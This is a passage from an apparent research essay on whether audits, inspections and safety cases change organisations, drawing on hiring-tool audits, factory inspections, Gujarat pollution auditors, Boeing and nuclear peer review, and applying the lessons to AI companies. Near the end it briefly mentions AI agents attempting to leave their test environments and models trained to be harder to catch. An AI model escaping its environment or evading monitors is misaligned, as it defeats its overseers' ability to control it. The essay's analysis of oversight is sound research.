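Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what happens inside a company after auditors publish their findings, which a product test can't show. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, they interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the US, in late 2019. The interviewees all worked on "responsible AI", the industry's term for making AI products fair and accountable, and included engineers, lawyers, product managers and policy staff.

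Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Many described it as taboo at their company. One said that people who raised a new concern faced the question "Whose job is this?" Volunteers also had trouble getting credit in their performance reviews. Under those conditions, a company may have published AI principles but have nobody accountable for a biased product.

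These organisations usually acted only when the press, a regulator or the law forced them to. Some staff took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. An audit like Gender Shades could therefore help staff at companies it never tested by making the threat of exposure more credible.

In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed, and it took their results to persuade the company to create a full-time team. This is fairly direct evidence that an evaluation can change how an organisation is set up. But the volunteers were not paid for this work, and some risked their careers by doing it. A company that relies on volunteers will miss any problem that nobody is willing to investigate in their spare time.

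A few organisations had reviewed their systems before problems became public, often with several teams sharing the work and lawyers overseeing it. But much of the pressure for these reviews still came from individual employees. One collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Many of the people interviewed wanted their company to make reviews routine, so that someone with a concern could work on the problem without first having to build support.

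Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary company with the problems found in the interviews. One recommendation from the workshop was to give people at several levels of an organisation the power to veto a system.

The study's interviews are better evidence of how these obstacles arise than of how common they are now. The researchers found participants partly through recommendations from other participants, so people who knew each other may have shared the same complaints. Everyone interviewed had a stake in responsible AI, and a product manager who had overruled one of them might have described events differently. The interviews took place about seven years ago, well before ChatGPT, and more companies have since created official roles for responsible AI work.

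### New York City's law on hiring tools

If companies mostly act under outside pressure, a legal duty to audit might work better than voluntary audits. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and has enforced since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Before employers use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote, they must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results, tell applicants about the tools and repeat the audit every year.

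The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but this is a rule of thumb. The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The law relies on job seekers to avoid employers with bad results and on employers to choose fairer tools in response.

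### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law came into force. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The researchers could not tell how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor, so two employers could use the same software and only one of them might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. An employer with no audit on its website might have had no such tool, decided that the law didn't apply, or carried out an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because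 nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying.

Employers also have a financial reason to publish nothing. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination claim that costs far more. The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The published results fit this explanation. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the earlier study, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.8. These tools may have been that fair, but we can infer little from this figure about tools without published audits.

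Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

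The audits themselves were also weak. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and this can change the result. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced only 4 of them. The published ratio would still be 0.8, but the true one would be:

$$\frac{44/120}{50/100} \approx 0.73$$

For tools that give applicants a score, the law requires the audit to count how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5% could publish an excellent ratio even if hardly any women reached the interview. The audit would be accurate, but its result would have little to do with who got the job.

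Some employers or auditors put each new report at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old result. This is perhaps the most serious problem for studying how audits affect employers. New York City keeps no public archive, so outsiders can compare one year with the next only if someone saved a copy. Raji and Buolamwini could show an effect because they had the earlier scores and ran the same test again. In New York, it is hard to tell whether a tool became fairer, let alone whether an audit was the reason.

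### Official reviews of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found errors in its checks of employers. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city also had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. These cases matter most because an employer who hides a tool is harder to catch than one who publishes a bad report.

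City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a secondary source. The word "possible" matters because the state's auditors face the same difficulty as the students in proving that a tool falls under the law. Still, a difference that large suggests that the city's reviewers were mostly checking what employers had chosen to show them.

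The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations and to look for violations more actively. Until then it had relied mainly on complaints. *Null Compliance* explains that few were likely, because job seekers who never learn that software rejected them don't know they have anything to complain about. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no complaints. DCI Consulting sells bias audits and would gain customers from stricter enforcement, but its account of the review agrees with the others.

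New York's own agencies have been slow to change after audits too. In 2023, the Comptroller reviewed how the city governs its use of AI, and a 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations (City & State, 2026). One remaining weakness is that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson told Route Fifty (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026) that the city's annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have become more honest about their tools, or they may have bought more of them. The longer list doesn't show whether anyone withdrew or corrected a tool because of a review.

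The Comptroller's follow-up is useful because it checks whether an organisation did what an earlier audit recommended. Local Law 144 has no equivalent check for employers. It requires a new audit each year but gives no guidance on how to correct a tool that performs badly.

### Why many audits lead to no action

New York's experience seems more typical than that of Gender Shades. For *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) searched computing conferences from 2018 to 2022 and collected 341 academic studies that evaluated an AI system or its data independently of the people who built it, in order to hold someone to account. They also examined audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. Some of the audit studies led to results such as a redesigned product, a recall, a new company policy or a ban, but the researchers describe such effects as fairly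 uncommon.

This may understate how often audits work. The search left out general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, which might publish some of the most influential audits. A study can also influence a company years later without anyone recording the connection. But academics choose what to audit and may pick systems they already suspect of doing harm. If companies often ignore even those results, they are unlikely to respond more strongly to a routine audit with a vaguer finding.

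Birhane and colleagues describe a trade-off that may partly explain this. Auditors who have a contract with a company can usually see more, but the company often chooses and pays them. Auditors without a contract can test whatever worries them and publish what they find, but they struggle to get data and risk retaliation. According to Mökander, activist researchers design audits to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction, whereas professional firms aim to reassure their clients. Gender Shades was an outside audit meant to provoke a reaction. Under Local Law 144, employers hire the auditor and publish the results themselves, so probably few of these audits contain bad news.

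Auditors also have many tools for setting standards and measuring how a system performs, but far fewer for discovering harms, explaining their results to others or pressing for changes. This is a finding of *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which catalogued 390 audit tools, including software, checklists and databases, and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. Practitioners often had to adapt existing tools or build their own. The paper also cites a survey of 152 auditors in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard procedure for the whole audit.

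A count of tools doesn't show how much people use them, and the researchers searched mostly in English, so they missed much of the world outside the West. Their conclusion still fits the earlier worked example, in which better decisions helped more than better testing. Better tools could help with follow-up, for instance by tracking whether a company ever resolved a finding, but they can't give testers the authority to stop a launch.

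### Auditing the organisation instead of the product

Gender Shades and the New York audits examined what a system does. Mökander contrasts this with process audits, which examine how an organisation governs its systems. A process audit checks accountability more directly, because auditors can ask who approved a system and whether anyone questioned the decision.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, gives companies a basis for this kind of audit. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. A company can pay a certification body to check whether it meets them. To be certified, the company will usually have to write down who is responsible for what, so certification should at least change its documentation. A certified company's own account of the benefits would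 be weak evidence, since it has paid for the certificate and wants customers to value it.

Much the same applies to AI impact assessments, in which an organisation describes who a system could affect and how it plans to prevent harm. An employer could write a thorough assessment of a hiring tool after deciding to buy it.

When Mökander reviewed the field in 2023, few researchers had studied AI auditing empirically, and those who worked on product audits seldom engaged with those who worked on process audits. Mökander recommends combining the two kinds of audit. This would be particularly useful in New York, where the published ratio doesn't show how the employer responded to it. If a hiring tool had a ratio of 0.6, an auditor doing a combined audit would report that figure, name the manager who received it and check whether she changed anything before the next round of applications.

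## Do inspections and audits change safety culture in other industries?

Researchers know more about the effects of inspecting factories than about the effects of auditing AI companies, partly because some governments have chosen workplaces for inspection by lottery. Without a lottery, comparing inspected workplaces with others is misleading, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects, so the fall may be wrongly attributed to an inspection.

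### Workplaces inspected at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

The researchers measured injuries by counting claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, instead of using the injury logs that companies must keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the company to improve them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous than before. Levine (2012) gave an example in testimony to Congress, which has the same title as the study. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of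 dollars for poor record-keeping. Afterward, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses, reduced sales or put firms out of business.

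The study is slightly weaker than a true randomised trial. The researchers knew which workplaces Cal/OSHA had drawn but not the full list it drew from, so they had to choose a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rates the study's evidence that inspections caused the decline as "moderate".

The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* that the workplaces OSHA drew had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). This probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about 20% of the workplaces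 it drew and later inspected 24% of those it hadn't drawn. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an inspection reduced a workplace's serious injuries by 9% over five years. The 3% is the safer figure, since the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

Random inspections probably make workplaces somewhat safer, but it is unclear whether they change the culture. Levine suggests that an employer might fix the violation, learn something from the inspector or become more aware of safety, but nobody measured which of these happened. Injuries could have stayed lower for five years because of new habits, or because of lasting physical fixes, such as a guard that an inspector ordered for a saw.

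### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the state regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

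In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
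| Who checks the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeat 20% of the measurements unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, auditors were often paid too little to cover the cost of measuring pollution, so some presumably never measured it. In that system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the invented figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports by 80%. Pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

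Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This is good evidence that dishonest reporting in Gujarat came from the old system rather than from having too many dishonest auditors. It also suggests that a code of ethics would have achieved little.

Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. They expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, a better-paid auditor could still accept a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. The reform also needed a regulator that punished polluters. The plants with the highest readings cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

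More frequent inspections alone had much less effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion experiment in which the regulator doubled its rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants. According to the team's earlier working paper, these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but they complied only slightly better. The researchers suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Johnson and colleagues similarly estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting its inspections better.

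Gujarat's regulator began requiring auditors to be randomly assigned in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Auditors and plants changed how they behaved under supervision, but the experiment doesn't show that managers came to care more about pollution. A plant might well return to its old ways if it could choose its auditor again.

### Hospitals

Hospitals are closer to AI companies in one respect, since much of their safety depends on the judgement of skilled staff, but the evidence on inspecting them is much more limited. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, found two controlled studies of outside inspection and rated the certainty of the evidence from both as very low.

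A randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals tested an accreditation programme. Over two years, hospitals in the programme raised their average compliance with its standards from 48% to 78%, while the other hospitals stayed at 43%. But the median improvement across eight indicators of the quality of care was only 2.4%. Only one of the nine hospitals in the programme earned accreditation during the study. This is roughly what decoupling would look like, because compliance improved much more than care did. It could also mean that two years was too short for better procedures to affect care.

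The other study tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in English hospitals before and after the government introduced infection-control inspections. Infections were already falling, and they did not fall faster afterwards.

A later study of English general practices, *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing*, found no overall link between inspections and prescribing. Prescribing changed slightly after inspections, but the changes varied with the practice's rating and cancelled each other out.

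Hospital staff are more positive. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes an earlier search that found 56 articles on the subject, mostly surveys of what staff, patients and others thought accreditation had achieved. Their views were favourable overall. Staff may notice improvements that the indicators miss, but after spending months preparing for an inspection, they also have reason to believe it was worthwhile. *Linking resilience and regulation across system levels in healthcare* reports that some hospital managers in Norway found inspections helpful for directing attention to particular risks, but it also reports a lack of trust in inspections and little motivation to learn from them.

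Voluntary schemes also miss the organisations that don't want to be inspected, as Flodgren and colleagues point out. The same problem arises with AI companies. Levine gives the extreme example of OSHA's voluntary safety programme, whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. A company can only join, and stay in, if its rate is below average, so even a useless programme would look successful on that measure.

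### Safety climate and accidents

The inspection trials measured injuries, pollution and compliance, but not culture. Psychologists have instead studied whether workplaces with a better safety climate have fewer accidents.

Organisations with better safety climates have fewer accidents on average, but the link is modest. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found only a weak relationship between safety climate and accidents, and it held up consistently only in studies that measured climate first and accidents later. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues looked at the two directions separately. They found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's climate and its later injuries, so climate accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in injuries. The correlation between injuries and later climate was slightly stronger, at about −0.29.

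People may rate their company's safety badly partly because they have just seen a colleague get hurt. A third factor, such as profit, could also affect both safety ratings and accident rates. A profitable plant can afford modern machines and enough staff, which prevents accidents and also convinces workers that management cares. Measuring safety climate before the accidents happen reduces the first problem but not the second, because a plant that was short of money last year is often still short of money this year.

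Experiments are more convincing, and Dov Zohar, who introduced the measure, published one in 2002. In a maintenance centre, interviewers repeatedly asked workers how often their supervisors had talked to them about safety. Some supervisors received the results every week, and their managers saw the results too. Unlike the control group, these supervisors began to talk about safety more often. Their workers then had fewer minor injuries, wore earplugs more and gave higher climate scores. This is close to the effect NIST hopes for, but the experiment took place at a single site, and measuring what supervisors do every week is very different from testing a product before launch.

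### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, as OpenAI's training runs now do. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005 with a Ministry of Defence project team.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded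 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

On paper, the Nimrod had everything an accountability procedure needs: a written assessment, a customer with the authority to reject it and an independent check. But everyone involved could assume that somebody else had thought the risks through. The case is an unusually clear example of what Power calls producing comfort. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and cost-cutting at the ministry, which had shifted attention from airworthiness to budgets.

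He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. He also wanted them to be short enough for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to use. Inquiries like his only look at safety cases that have failed, so the Nimrod inquiry shows how a safety case can become a paper exercise but not how often this happens.

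### What Boeing's employees understood

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kroll and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to business pressure, which led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had performed well on a military tanker, but the version on the MAX had important differences that nobody explained to pilots.

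Boeing then created a safety committee on its board, expanded its safety management system and promoted a channel called Speak Up for reporting concerns. Congress ordered an expert review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed more than 250 people before publishing its report in February 2024.

Boeing's safety management documents were largely in order and reflected international and US standards. But the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees could not explain their part in the safety system, partly because the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing. Some doubted that the reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

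An outsider who scored only the documents, as SaferAI did with AI companies' frameworks, would have missed all of this. The panel had no comparable interviews from before the crashes, so it could not tell whether Boeing's culture had improved or hardly changed. Either way, about five years after the two disasters, and despite strong reasons to reform, Boeing's procedures were much better than its staff's understanding of them.

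### Peer review in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is often cited as a success. The US nuclear industry founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people at work and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives hear one another's grades, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

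The main evidence in INPO's favour is a downward trend in automatic reactor shutdowns. In 1980, a typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong. By 2010, a typical reactor had no such shutdowns in a year. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how peer pressure had changed the way companies ran their plants. In 2011, the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling.

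The nuclear record is weaker evidence than the California study, even though the improvement is far larger. Every US nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation became much stricter at the same time, and operators gained decades of experience. A reactor also earns nothing while it is shut down, so companies had a financial reason to fix the same problems.

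Individual cases suggest that INPO needed the regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors had found the damage.

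INPO probably helped. Its teams watch daily work and include people who do the same jobs at other plants, which makes it harder for a plant to satisfy them with documents. But INPO works alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so anyone who cites it as proof that an industry can regulate itself should explain what would fill the regulator's role.

### Supervisors who assess a bank's culture

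Since the 2008 financial crisis, some bank supervisors have tried to assess culture directly. *Supervisors on Supervision*, published by Starling Insights, includes mostly anonymous comments from people involved. These are opinions based on experience, not a test of results, and the publisher has an interest in the subject because it is connected to a company that sells tools for managing culture risk.

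Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, has one of the more thorough methods for assessing risk culture. It interviews an institution's directors, managers and staff, runs focus groups and surveys, and compares what people say with the institution's documents. Afterwards, it tracks whether the institution makes the changes it agreed to. In Singapore, supervisors ask bank employees what behaviour they think the bank wants from them.

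Several participants had learned to distrust tidy documents. One recalled a bank's risk committee that tracked about 200 risks on a colour-coded chart, all but three of them green. This person took this to mean that staff did not tell the board about a problem until the last minute. Another described failed banks whose limits and warnings had worked as designed until managers overrode them for the sake of a client or revenue. According to Starling Insights, a bank can also have the three lines model in place without knowing whether it works.

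One participant asks directors what they would do with a trader who broke every limit and lost $2 billion. They say they would fire him and call the police. If the trader had broken the same limits but made $2 billion, they suggest a stern letter and a smaller bonus. An AI company's board could answer a similar question about an executive who skips a required test before a very successful launch.

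The participants are less sure about how to improve a bad culture. Many say that senior leaders must set a good example but that this has had limited success, and that banks tend to choose superficial fixes. A zero-tolerance policy can backfire, because employees who fear losing their bonus or job over any mistake will concentrate on obeying one rule and forget its purpose.

Punishing a company for its culture is also hard. An Australian law from 2001 lets prosecutors prove a company's guilt partly by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. According to a participant who had opposed the law, no prosecutor had used it by 2025. A case about culture rests on patterns and circumstantial evidence, unlike a breach of a capital requirement, which can be calculated. One participant therefore suggests that supervisors ask only whether a bank has fallen below what is acceptable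 for its type of business, without trying to rank good cultures.

None of this shows that banks behave better when supervisors assess their culture. Supervisors may be right that problems in behaviour appear before financial problems, but to show this they would need to compare their early judgements with what later happened at each bank, including the banks that worried them but did not get into trouble.

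### What carries over to AI companies

The lesson from Gujarat transfers best because it concerns the relationship between auditor and client and has little to do with pollution. AI evaluators also depend on the companies they check for access, even when the companies don't pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, research into other ways of paying auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. The last idea resembles the repeated measurements in Gujarat. AI companies could start on it soon by having a second team rerun a random sample of the first team's tests.

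Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had between 34 and 42 audit firms during the experiment, all certified to do the same work. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well, and they specialise in different things. If only one of them knows how to check for sabotage, random assignment would often choose one that can't.

There are also few frontier developers, which rules out anything like the federal OSHA study, which covered more than 13,000 workplaces and still could not quite establish a 3% effect. But the small number could strengthen peer pressure, since a dozen chief executives can meet in one room. Nuclear companies cooperated because an accident at one plant could have closed them all. AI companies also seem to face some risk from each other's failures, and Anthropic searched its own transcripts only after OpenAI's public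 embarrassment. The comparison has limits, because most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost little by helping each other, while an AI company that shows a rival how it trains and tests its models may lose customers to that rival.

Another difference is that AI systems change faster. A nuclear plant keeps much the same design for decades, so a two-year-old review still describes the same machine. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It suggests thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring of the rest, with extra reviews after a major release or incident. On this view, an audit of who can stop a launch should stay useful for longer than a test of the model itself. But procedures can also change too often for staff to keep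 track of them, as happened at Boeing.

The greatest difference between factories and AI is the kind of harm. Factory injuries happen every year, so managers can see whether a fix has worked, and inspections can be useful even if they miss some hazards. Johnson and colleagues estimate that inspections prevent 9% of serious injuries. Across workplaces with 1,000 such injuries a year, that would prevent 90. The same proportional reduction would lower a 1% annual risk of a catastrophe only to 0.91%, and nobody would be able to observe the improvement. Evaluations would need to work far better for AI than inspections have for factories, without most of the feedback that helps factories improve.

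Nuclear operators partly solved this by counting unplanned shutdowns, which happen much more often than meltdowns and have some of the same causes. AI companies could similarly count attempts by agents to leave their test environments. But while engineers understand fairly well how a shutdown can lead to a damaged reactor core, nobody yet knows how closely today's escape attempts are related to the disasters that AI companies fear most. A company might also lower the count by training its models to be harder to catch.

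Finally, the inspectors in these studies usually had an agreed standard. Two teams in Gujarat could take water from the same outlet, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with the same legal limit. Careful evaluators of an AI model may still disagree about whether it could help someone build a weapon. As *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, standards for how AI companies work with outside assessors are still at an early stage, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

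Inspectors could already check some things at AI companies much as they do in factories, such as whether monitors cover every agent they are supposed to and whether engineers completed last quarter's fixes. The results from the South African hospitals suggest that companies would soon score well on these checks. Inspectors would therefore also need to ask the staff, as the Boeing panel did.

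## How could the effect be measured in AI companies?

Researchers first have to decide what to measure to find out whether risk evaluations change an AI company. NIST has not yet measured the effects of its own framework, so researchers have no official list of measures to start from. They need separate measures for changes in documents, decisions and behaviour.

### Measures on paper and in decisions

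In principle, the simplest measure is the share of serious risks that have one named owner. But the imaginary company could name an owner for each of 40 risks in an afternoon without making sure they know what they are responsible for. A researcher could phone the owners and ask. If only 28 know, only 28 of the risks have an owner in practice. Boeing's staff would probably have done badly on this check, since many could not explain their part in the safety system.

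Researchers could also count the rules that a company made stricter or looser after an evaluation. Counting all changes together would mislead, because some changes weaken a rule, such as replacing "will" with "may". Two readers who don't know which company wrote a rule could separately mark each change as stricter, looser or neither.

The obvious way to measure the effect on decisions is to calculate the share of evaluations that changed a decision. The company would have to write down its plans before each result, including the launch date and the safeguards, and later record what it did. Suppose it runs 40 evaluations in a year, 8 of them give bad results, and it changes its plans after 6 of those 8. The share is only 15%, even though the company acted on 75% of its bad results. The share may also be low because engineers prepared the safeguards in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude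 Opus 4, or high because executives wrote careless plans that they expected to change.

The dates of evaluations and decisions also matter, since an evaluation can't influence a decision the company has already made. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model. OpenAI said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Those tests could still have affected the public release, but not the earlier decision to let staff use the model.

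The time a company takes to close a finding shows whether engineers do the work that executives order. The average can be misleading if it leaves out open findings. A company that fixes 6 easy problems in 5 days each and ignores 4 hard ones for 200 days can report an average of 5 days. Companies should also report how many findings are still open after, say, 90 days, and who checked the fixes.

An exception is a decision to go ahead without a step that the rules require. A company that records no exceptions may be disciplined, its rules may be so loose that nobody needs one, or staff may skip steps without asking. Researchers should also count each decision that a rule doesn't apply. Otherwise they would miss cases like the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI never called an exception.

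### Measures of behaviour

Near-miss reports are especially hard to interpret. If staff at the imaginary company report 10 near misses one year and 30 the next, they may trust their managers more, or the work may have become more dangerous. An independent count can help separate these explanations. Suppose automated monitors recorded 40 near misses in the first year, including all 10 that staff reported, and 60 in the second, including all 30. Staff then reported 25% of the known near misses in the first year and 50% in the second, so both danger and openness probably increased. This comparison fails if the monitors covered more of the company's work in the second year. That would be a problem at OpenAI, which greatly extended its monitoring in 2026.

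An anonymous survey of workplace climate could ask testers whether they would report a mistake in a safety test on the night before a launch. Average scores on such a survey can rise just because unhappy people leave. Suppose that in a team of 20, 15 people rate the company's openness 4 out of 5 and the other 5 rate it 2. The average is 3.5. If those 5 resign, it rises to 4, although nobody has changed their mind. The survey should therefore include people who left recently. An outside organisation should run it and publish the response rate, because frightened employees may not answer.

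Researchers could also compare the pay, promotions and departures of employees who raised a serious concern with those of colleagues in similar jobs over the following two years. There would be few cases, and individual ones would be hard to judge, as the three dismissals at OpenAI show. A lack of reported retaliation would also be hard to interpret, because employees may be too afraid to object in the first place. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed in 2026 about how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on this point. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation.

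A drill would avoid some of these problems. The company could plant an error in a draft test report and record how many readers point it out and how soon. This would measure behaviour directly, at least until staff learn to expect planted errors.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

Public grades already exist, which makes them a tempting substitute for all this work. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first of four editions in which invited experts graded AI companies on their safety practices. The later editions were the *AI Safety Index* (2025) of July, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) of December, and one published in July 2026. The table shows the overall grades, with scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

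| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
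| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The grades for governance and accountability, one of six areas that make up the overall grade, moved more erratically.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | D+ | C- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | D | C- | C- |
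| Meta | D- | D- | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D+ | D | F |
| xAI | F | C- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | D+ | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Four of the six companies in the first edition had higher overall scores by July 2026, but the institute also changed how it graded them, so the increases may not be an effect of public grading.

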